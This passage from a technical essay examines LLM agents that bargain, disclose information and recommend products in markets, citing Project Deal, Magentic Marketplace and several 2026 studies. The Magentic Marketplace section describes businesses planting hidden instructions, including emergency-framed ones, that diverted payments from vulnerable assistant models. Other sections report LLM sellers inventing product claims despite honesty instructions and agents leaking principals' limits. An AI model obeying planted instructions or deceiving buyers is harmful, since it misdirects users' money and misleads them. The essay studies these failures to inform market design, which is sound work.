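If one agent bids honestly, welfare rises, but that agent's principal loses about a quarter of its gain. A seller that knows the buyer bids honestly can do even better by asking 2c/3 + 1/3, which cuts the buyer's average gain to 0.037. If the buyer's agent states its limit in the chat, the seller asks for that amount and the buyer gains nothing. A designer who measured only efficiency would miss this loss, because the outcome is fully efficient.

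These losses occur only if the other side uses what it learns, and experiments that vary what agents know suggest that current models often don't. Agents can also violate the assumption that traders never accept a loss. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents built on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra sometimes treated their price limit as a target, so the researchers repeated in the prompt that the limit was absolute. The agents then traded in about 92% of cases, above a bound of about 74% that theorists had derived for related settings. This is consistent with the theory because the bound applies only to traders in equilibrium, and agents that exaggerate less than they profitably could will close more deals.

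A designer who cannot count on equilibrium behaviour may do best with a posted price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces the equilibrium assumption with traders who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. If the designer can't observe how many steps each trader takes, the only mechanisms that lead traders to report truthfully are posted prices chosen at random. In the uniform case, a well-chosen posted price loses 9 percentage points of efficiency, but even a poor reasoner can follow its rules. Choosing a good price is harder for a second-hand bicycle, because the platform has little idea what the traders think it is worth.

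### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal measured how much a stronger agent benefits its principal when the goods are real. Each of the 69 employees received a budget of $100, and their agents traded for a week in the company's Slack channels without a fixed bargaining protocol. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know about this difference, or that only one of the all-Opus markets would lead to real exchanges. That market produced 186 deals from more than 500 listed items.

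Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than participants with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). These differences are large next to a median price of $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make, and Opus may also have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

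Anthropic found no significant benefit for participants who had told their agents to drive a hard bargain. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell. They received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and after adjusting for this the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was also not significant. These results are only weak evidence that such instructions don't matter, because participants chose their own instructions and a sample of 69 could easily miss a moderate effect.

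The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their purchases and sales under Opus higher and 11 ranked those under Haiku higher, a split that chance could explain. These participants could compare four results, but in a real market they would see only one, so a disadvantage would be even harder to detect.

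The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. Anthropic also did not make the market especially competitive. A company's purchasing agent would face sellers with much more at stake, some of whom might try to trick it into revealing its price limit.

### How agents bargain, and what they leave on the table

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, LLMs and purpose-built programs in the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each of the other colours. Without chatting, players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or reject each offer. The game ends after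 nine proposals.

The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, two 2024 models that are now far out of date. They also wrote Bayesian agents, programs that keep a probability for each possible set of the others' values and update it after every acceptance or refusal. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the group's maximum possible gain with full information. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69%, and Gemini between 42% and 45%.

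People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The LLMs often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and proposed many trades that would have left them worse off. Other LLMs usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and gained the most, although the other players often rejected their proposals. A refusal does little harm in this game because another proposal soon follows, and the Bayesian agents learn something from it about the other players' values.

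Each group contained only one kind of player, so the study doesn't show how much GPT-4o would have lost to a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agents also had the advantage of being designed for this exact game.

Later models bargain harder. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models available in 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranges for the buyer's and seller's price limits overlapped, and in a third of the cases no worthwhile deal existed. A model that opened far above its cost and then came down gradually had both the largest share of the gains and the highest deal rate. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures. Opening prices also mattered with older models. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues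 (2026), lowering the seller's first price for a camera from $550 to $520 reduced the average deal price by $5 to $15.

The tournament compared different models, and the winner may simply have been better at judging when to stop, so the result does not show that a tough agent can get better prices without losing deals, which would contradict the theory. *TERMS-Bench* compared each of 13 models with itself in the two roles. As sellers, nearly all captured a larger share of the gains than they did as buyers, and none closed more deals. The deal rate of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was 99.8% as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller. Here a better price came with more missed deals, as in the split-the-difference equilibrium.

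The largest recent comparison with theory is *When LLM Agents Negotiate* by Liang and Xu (2026). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba carried out 9,840 negotiations over how much a buyer would order and what it would pay in total. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The prompts said that a deal loses some of its value each round, and by that measure the delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible gains. For two programs that exchange messages in seconds, the real loss would usually be much smaller.

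The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. A company that uses a weaker model to save money should therefore have ordinary software check the profit on every deal before it becomes binding.

Liang and Xu also found that the better model doesn't always get the better price. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' best models, the best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains as a seller. In Project Deal, the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller, but both models came from one company, so the result may not hold between companies.

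### Choosing an agent is a game too

Before the agents bargain, each principal chooses an agent, and what each principal earns depends on both choices. In the uniform case, suppose each can use either an honest agent or one that shades as in equilibrium. Against an honest opponent, a shading agent earns 0.107 and an honest one earns 0.083. Against a shading opponent, a shading agent earns 0.070 and an honest one earns 0.052. Both principals therefore choose shading agents and get 0.070 each, although two honest agents would have earned them 0.083 each.

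Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, for bargaining profit. One version, trained only as a seller, charged untrained buyers more on average than their limits, so the buyers lost money. When the researchers trained the model to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals, and welfare fell by as much as 14% of the available gains.

An agent's prompt can affect its share of the gains from a deal. Liang and Xu's prompts gave each agent a number for its patience, and differences in this number accounted for 90% of the variation that their experimental design could explain in how agents split the gains. A company in a hurry can still tell its agent to be patient. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no clear difference. The results may differ because Liang and Xu told both agents how patient the other was, while Project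 Deal agents couldn't see the other side's prompt. An instruction to be patient probably helps less if the other side doesn't know about it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz formally model this earlier game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. Each principal i picks an agent aᵢ, a combination of model, prompt, tools and training, from a set Aᵢ. The agents then interact, and principal i receives an expected payoff uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), which includes the cost of running its agent.

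In the first example, two companies negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation slightly more efficient, but it mainly shifts bargaining power to its owner. Each cell lists the first company's payoff, then the second's.

| Second company | First: strong | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
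| Strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first company does better with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool, so each earns 3.90. Both would earn more if they used strong models without the tool, but each would then have a reason to switch.

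Measured payoffs also depend on which models are paired. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) ran ten open-weight models against one another in five games. In one of these, Chicken, a player gains by daring if the other yields, but both do badly if both dare. An 8-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family dared in 96% of rounds, while its 3-billion and 30-billion siblings never did. A principal should therefore choose a yielding model against the daring one and the daring model against a yielding one, but in practice it may not know which model it faces. In the paper's tests, even the best method for learning from results which model to use did worse than staying with the best single model.

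### What a mediator can do

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, should influence which agents the principals choose. The mediator can do this in several ways.

The platform in the example can remove options, such as by banning the price tool. Both companies then choose cheap models, and the first earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company earns 0.05 less and would presumably object unless the first shared some of its gain.

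The platform can offer payments. Suppose two companies must choose whether their agents will negotiate in free text or in a structured format. If both choose free text, the first company earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose the structured format, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any company that chooses free text when the other does not. This makes free text the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never pays the bonus. But the companies must believe the promise, and the platform must be able to afford the bonus if one of them makes a mistake.

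The platform can also make recommendations. In the same example, it could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend that format to both companies. Neither company gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each earns 4 on average. Finally, a platform that knows more than the companies, for instance about what users want, can influence their choices by deciding how much to reveal.

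Madmon and Tennenholtz applied these ideas to results from GLEE, a set of bargaining experiments with 13 older models. In the only equilibrium, one side uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised total welfare by 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving vouchers to principals when both sides followed the recommendation, raised total welfare by about 30%. The vouchers cost the platform about a third of that improvement.

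The first of these results is fragile. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays on the list, both sides choosing it is another equilibrium, with lower welfare than under no restriction. A platform also needs accurate payoffs for every pair of models, and must measure them again whenever a new model comes out. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs of each pairing before more runs stopped revealing new differences between models.

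A mediator cannot avoid the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem by requiring both sides to use the mediator's honest agents, because each principal still writes its agent's prompt. In the split-the-difference auction, a buyer whose value is 0.8 would write 0.62 as its limit, and the honest agent would bid 0.62. The prompt now serves as the buyer's report, so the theorem applies to it as it did to the bid.

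Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation and harm developers whose models the mediator disfavours. They calculate the best recommendations for a mediator that wants to maximise welfare minus the cost of its vouchers. A platform that earns a commission on some models could use the same method to maximise its own revenue.

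## Deciding what each agent is told about the others

Besides influencing which agents the principals choose, a platform can decide what each agent knows about the others. A buyer's agent needs to know that its principal would pay up to $900, because otherwise it can't tell which offers to accept. If the seller's agent learns the same number, it can ask for $900.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much a user can lose from such a leak. The agents under test negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated user. Their opponent was a program that, once it learned the user's limit, offered exactly that amount and refused to change the offer. A rule-based agent that kept the limit secret obtained 70% of the gain that a faithful agent could reach. When the same agent added one sentence stating the limit, it obtained nothing. Seventeen open-weight models stated the limit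 in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one stated it more often than they accepted a deal that violated it.

LLM opponents are often less ruthless than Liu's program. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models in negotiations where only one side knew both limits, and the side that knew less got the better price in every case. With Claude Opus 4.7, for example, sellers that knew the buyer's limit got 28% of the possible gains, while buyers that knew only a range for the seller's limit got 69%. The uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, which they rarely did when both sides knew everything. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. But a principal should not rely on this, because the profit-trained seller that overcharged buyers in the same study knew their limits.

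### When knowing more makes everyone worse off

Economists call the choice of what each participant learns information design. Unlike mechanism design, it leaves the rules of the exchange unchanged.

David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a lone decision-maker never does worse, on average, with a more informative source, since it can always ignore the extra detail. This argument fails in a game because the other players also act on what they learn.

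Suppose roadworks will close one of two streets, with equal probability, and each street has one shop. The shop on the open street takes in $100 if it has hired staff for $20. The other takes in nothing, and a shop without income must borrow, which costs it $30. A shop on its own that doesn't know which street will close hires staff and ends up with $80 or −$50, an average of $15. If it knows, it saves the wages when its street is closed, and its average rises to $25.

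Now suppose that the shops' agents can agree to share all profits equally. If neither knows which street will close, both sign the agreement. Together the shops take in $100 and spend $40, so each ends up with $30. If the city announces the closure before they sign, the agent for the shop on the open street refuses, and each shop is back to $25 on average. The announcement would help either shop on its own, but it costs each of them $5 when they can make a deal. If the city waits until they have signed, only the open shop hires staff and each earns $40. A designer can therefore greatly affect the outcome by changing when agents learn something.

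Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) concludes that, in an economy that only trades existing goods, a community should pay an outsider nothing to tell all its members at once which future will occur. Any one member would still pay to find out first.

### Ten models in three markets

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM agents respond to such information. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market, and varied only what each agent knew about the others. They instructed every agent to maximise its own gain, and in the main tests all the agents in a market ran on the same model.

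In the trading game, agents A and B each hold several units of one resource and one unit of another, and they have eight messages to agree on an exchange. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller alternate offers for one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price, at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair then follows the split-the-difference rule, and the auction stops at the first pair that fails to trade.

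At the lowest level of disclosure, agents learn nothing about the others' values or costs. At the middle level, depending on the market, they learn which resource the other agent prefers, whether a profitable deal exists, or how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. At the highest level, they learn the exact values and costs.

The researchers scored both the best deal that the agents proposed (Q) and the outcome they reached (W). In the auction, Q counts the gains that would result if every profitable pair formed by the bids and asks had traded. Each score runs from 0 for no trade to 1 for the best possible result, and the gap L = Q − W is value that the agents found but did not realise. In the trading game and the auction, both scores measure welfare. In bargaining, every deal creates the same welfare, so the scores measure how evenly the price divides it:

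W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no deal scores 0.

| Market and measure | Model | W, middle level | W, exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, share of possible welfare | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trading, share of possible welfare | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading, share of possible welfare | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
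| Trading, share of possible welfare | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Bargaining, evenness (six messages) | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, evenness (six messages) | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bargaining, evenness (six messages) | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, share of possible welfare | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, share of possible welfare | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
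| Auction, share of possible welfare | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, share of possible welfare | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

One of the trading markets shows how telling an agent the other's exact values can reduce welfare. Agent A holds three units of X and one of Y, and agent B holds one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. If A trades three units of X for three of Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270. But if A knows B's values, it can work out that B would still profit from giving three units of Y for one of X. That trade gains A 120 and B 80, which quadruples A's gain but cuts the total by a third, from 300 to 200. If A knows only that B prefers X, it can't tell how unfavorable a trade B would accept.

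Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets where B had more room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 per negotiation with exact values, up from 0.63 without them. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible welfare, while A's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with exact values, but the total gain in its negotiations still rose. Claude Sonnet 5 made extractive counteroffers with and without the exact values, but it used the values to propose better trades. Without the exact values, both of these models had been far from the maximum total gain, so they had more room to improve.

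Grok 4.7's low score in bargaining reflects an uneven split of the gains, not a loss of welfare. With exact values it reached a deal every time, up from 80%, so welfare rose to its maximum. But sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. The agent that starts can also make the last offer, and in theory the other agent should then accept any gain, however small. GPT-5.1 came even closer to this theoretical result when only one offer was allowed. Sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they made that offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. With six messages, seven of the ten models divided the gains more evenly when they had exact values.

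Nine of the ten models lost welfare in the auction. The bids and asks still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, with Q above 99% at both levels, but many of the pairs failed to trade. Suppose a buyer with a value of 80 meets a seller with a cost of 30. If the seller knows the buyer's value and asks for 70, while the buyer knows the seller's cost and bids 40, they don't trade and lose a gain of 50. With exact values, sellers of every model asked for prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only one whose welfare rose, bid further below their values.

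In theory, the pair could avoid these losses by both naming 55, which would be an equilibrium. But both naming 40 or both naming 70 would also be an equilibrium, and agents that name a price only once have no way to agree on which to use. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that some missed trades are unavoidable when limits are private, but here the agents missed more trades when the limits were public.

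The auction result also held when different models faced each other. Each of the six pairings tested lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points of welfare. But the study's error estimates cover differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary when it replays the same market. All the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might change their demands.

### What to disclose, and to whom

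The same disclosure had opposite effects on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a designer should retest any policy when participants change models. Still, the experiments give some idea of when each policy is likely to work.

Disclosing nothing protects the principals' limits, and it reduces welfare less when the agents have more time to talk. In a test with trading markets, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's welfare by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by just 2.8 when they knew everything. However, an agent's offers can reveal its limit even if its messages don't. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated buyers whose offers rose toward their budgets along a fixed type of curve. Standard machine-learning models could infer the budget closely in 82% to 83% of cases. Adding random noise to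 the offers cut this to between 33% and 40%, but it also cut the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90%. The models had trained only on offers without noise, so models trained on noisy offers would probably infer more. LLM agents don't concede along such a regular curve, which may make their limits harder to infer.

Rankings are a sensible starting point for simple markets with capable agents. They help agents find a good trade without showing how much the other side would give up for it. In the auction, they also left both sides less certain how greedy they could safely be.

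Exact values become more useful as the number of possible deals grows. With ten resources to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved more welfare with exact values than with rankings, and the tenth did about equally well. GPT-5.1's welfare rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. A supply contract that covers volume, delivery dates and warranties may be closer to this case than to the sale of a loaf of bread. If only one side receives the exact values, it also matters who makes the offer. When only one offer was allowed, informing only the seller raised the seller's gain for all ten models if the seller made the offer, but did not help the seller for nine of them if the buyer made it.

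A designer can also give exact values only to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models. A third copy of the model, instructed to maximise the total gain, proposed a trade that each agent could accept or reject in private. With exact values, the mediator came close to maximum welfare. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With less information, direct negotiation beat mediation because the agents could learn from each other by talking.

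This comparison changed the proposer's goal, the protocol, and who received the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The mediator also received the agents' true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents for theirs, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to it too.

### When the disclosed numbers are false

False information is a practical concern in procurement. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart already has LLM agents from Pactum negotiating small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had LLM agents play suppliers and retailers negotiating a wholesale price and an order quantity under uncertain demand. Information about the supplier's cost was public, private, ambiguous or deceptive. The researchers compared the agents with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman.

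The agents were more inclined than people to reach agreement. This made the supply chain more efficient but may have made the division less equal. In a later summary, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) add that the agents were less efficient when suppliers withheld their costs. They also suggest that the agents treat any agreement as better than none, perhaps because training on human feedback rewards cooperative answers.

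In the deceptive condition, the researchers gave agents costs that were higher than their real ones. This could improve the supplier's result at the expense of the retailer and the whole supply chain. The supplier's agent doesn't have to lie, because the false cost is the only one it has been given. A platform that published every prompt would publish the same false number. Full disclosure therefore gives principals another reason to write false limits into their agents' prompts.

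### Proving what an agent knew or which rule it followed

Buyers have reason to be suspicious when a seller's agent sets a personal price. In a field experiment by Dubé and Misra, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total gains by 23%, although most consumers paid less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites this experiment and models mathematically what a buyer's agent could ask a seller's agent to prove.

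In the model, the seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on at least a share σ. Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of the value, mS for the seller's agent and mB for the buyer's. They can trade only if

(1 − η) mS ≤ (1 − σ) mB.

Even if both principals choose the same share, the deal fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher.

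Suppose a product is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's data identifies the true value 78% of the time and the buyer's data 72% of the time. Both principals have settled on the buyer keeping 20% of the value, and both sets of data point to the high value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $256 and asks for 80% of that, about $205. The buyer's agent estimates it at $244 and will pay at most $195, so they make no deal.

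Now suppose the seller's agent can prove that its data pointed to the high value. The buyer's agent combines this with its own evidence, raises its estimate to $280 and its highest price to $224, and accepts. If the buyer's own data had pointed to the low value, the same proof would raise its highest price only to $173, and it would still refuse.

The buyer's agent may instead suspect that the seller's agent asks for $205 whatever its data shows. A proof that the seller's agent followed the promised rule removes this suspicion. In the example, it can even replace the proof about the data. Under the rule, a seller's agent with unfavourable data would have asked for only $115, so a price of $205 shows that the data was favourable. If the buyer already knows that the seller's agent follows the rule, neither proof adds anything. The proofs also don't help when the promises conflict. If the seller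 offers a share of 10% and the buyer insists on 20%, their agents can't trade even if they agree on the value.

Xie also shows that being able to prove which rule an agent followed can change the instructions principals write. In one numerical example, a seller who can't prove this leaves its agent free to charge high prices, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove it, the seller restricts its agent to the lower price, and the buyer's demand drops to 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. This result assumes that a seller's restraint earns only a fifth as much future goodwill without proof as with it. If it earned more than about 70% as much, the seller would restrain its agent even without proof.

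Sellers may supply too little proof about the rule, because they bear its cost while buyers are saved the trouble of checking. They may supply too much proof about the data if it only justifies a higher price without creating new trades. The proofs can show that an agent applied a certain rule to certain inputs, but not that the inputs were true. In the supply-chain case, a supplier's agent with a false cost in its prompt could therefore pass both checks.

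## Recommendation when sellers compete for an agent's choice

An agent that recommends products usually has to rely on what the sellers write about them. Suppose a shopper wants a waterproof jacket. Ten sellers offer jackets at the same price, but only five of the jackets keep out the rain. The agent can't test them, so it picks at random among the listings that include the word "waterproof". If all the sellers are honest, each seller of a waterproof jacket has a one in five chance of making the sale. But a seller with a leaky jacket can raise its chance from zero to one in six by adding the word. Once all five sellers of leaky jackets have added it, the shopper gets a leaky jacket half the time.

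Recommendation is therefore a mechanism, even if nobody designed it as one. A seller's type is the quality of its product, its message is the listing, and the agent's selection rule turns the listings into a sale. The rule may exist only as a prompt and a model's tendencies, but sellers can learn it by changing their listings and watching their sales. In the example, honesty is not an equilibrium because the claims are cheap talk, meaning that a false one costs the seller nothing. The honest sellers lose half their sales, and if waterproof fabric is expensive, some of them will stop offering it.

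LLM sellers competing for buyers can make false claims even when told to be honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write competing product listings. They instructed the models to claim only what was true, but also told them that buyers favour the listing with the most attractive features. Of the claims the models added, 63% to 80% were false. Five other wordings of the honesty instruction did not reliably help.

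The lies also worked on LLM buyers. Given an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false one at least 95% of the time. Gemma 3 chose it 80% of the time when it had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. These are small or old models, but any buyer who believes the claims in a listing would choose the same way.

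### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examines how agents choose in a simulated market where both customers and businesses use them. Each customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. Customers want either Mexican food or a contractor, and each request names one to three items and one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searches a catalogue, questions businesses, receives order proposals and pays for one. At first it doesn't know which businesses meet the requirements or what they charge, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

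The utility that customer i gets from transaction j is

Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢ × Fᵢⱼ − Pⱼ,

where Pⱼ is the price and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ is the value of a full match, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the requested items. For example, suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. A full match is worth $22, so buying the dish for $10 at the right kind of restaurant yields a utility of $12. Paying $10 at a restaurant without music yields −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so it falls when a customer pays more even though the money isn't lost.

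The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all released in 2024 or 2025, and ran each experiment five times. With perfect search, where each assistant received the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum welfare. They did better than a rule that picks at random among the businesses meeting every requirement, which means they also found good prices.

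With ordinary search, the assistants wrote their own queries and got pages of ten results matched on menu items. Welfare was lower than with perfect search, but the proprietary models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the other requirements, which often leads to paying for a meal the customer can't use. The open-weight models lost more welfare from the switch to ordinary search. One of them, Qwen3-14B, did badly even with perfect search, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

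When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list of results was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads some assistants to contact unsuitable businesses, and that the assistants then accept one of the first proposals they receive.

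### Manipulation and the first proposal

The researchers also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three kinds were familiar from advertising: invented awards and certificates, invented reviews and popularity figures, and frightening claims about competitors. Two other kinds were hidden instructions to the assistant, one written plainly and the other presented as an emergency.

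None of these had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also mostly failed on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the emergency version had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. Invented credentials and popularity figures also increased the payments it received from the two small models.

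A model that resists false claims may still compare offers badly. When several proposals reached an assistant one after another, it chose the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulation, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. But with contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of only 4.5.

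The phrase "over quality" may also be too strong. In a companion test of whether the order of search results matters, the three businesses were identical, and the proposals seem to have been equally good too. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers. The drop in welfare with longer lists is better evidence of harm, but it could have other causes.

No one seems to have published a rerun of this test on the models of late 2026. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests what booking agents prefer, first checks that a model isn't just choosing by order. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge by adding a marketing phrase, found that shopping agents strongly favour whatever comes first. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), agents in the ACES benchmark chose products from the top half of the page 77% of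 the time. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the order of search results had almost no effect on the better models' choices, perhaps because they could question the businesses before choosing.

Newer models are also open to persuasion. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a line about high past sales cut the accuracy of shopping choices by 18.5% to 24.5% in every model tested.

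### What a seller gains by answering first

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from their sales, as a rational seller would. A simple model indicates what such a seller would do. Suppose three sellers can each provide a meal at a cost of $8, and one of them always answers first. With probability β, an assistant buys from the first seller whose price it finds acceptable. Otherwise it waits for all three proposals and takes the cheapest.

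The two slower sellers can make a sale only when the assistant compares, so they undercut each other until both charge $8. The fast seller can't profit by joining them. It does best to charge the highest price that an assistant will accept, V, and sell only to those that don't compare. The average price is then

8 + β(V − 8).

The experiment gives a rough estimate of β. If an assistant that compares three equal offers chooses each a third of the time, the first offer's total share is s = β + (1 − β)/3, so β = (3s − 1)/2. The table shows the average price when assistants accept any price up to the customer's value of $22 and when they refuse to pay more than the usual price of $11.

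| First proposal's share in the test | β | Average price, limit of $22 | Average price, limit of $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 60% | 0.4 | $13.60 | $9.20 |
| 80% | 0.7 | $17.80 | $10.10 |
| 100% | 1 | $22.00 | $11.00 |

Even the mildest bias in the experiment would let a fast seller overcharge. At a share of 60% and a limit of $22, it earns an average of $5.60 per request, while its rivals earn nothing. Each seller would therefore pay up to $5.60 per request to be the fastest. If they all invest in speed, much of that profit goes to computing costs without improving the food. A seller could also save time by sending a proposal before checking whether it has live music. If it doesn't, the customer would pay for a meal worth nothing to them.

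The model assumes that assistants ignore price until it reaches a fixed limit, which is probably an exaggeration, but it still points to some easy remedies. A price limit close to the usual price removes most of the overcharging. The platform can also hold all proposals for, say, 30 seconds and deliver them together in random order, so that replying faster within that window gives no advantage. Random order does not stop an agent from favouring the top of the list, but it gives every seller the same chance of being there. Since proposals in Magentic Marketplace list items and prices in a fixed format, ordinary software could also sort them by price. The language model would then only have to judge which ones meet the customer's requirements.

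### Penalising false claims without knowing the truth

These remedies make price and speed less of a problem, but the seller can still lie about the jacket. A platform can rarely check such claims itself. It receives complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

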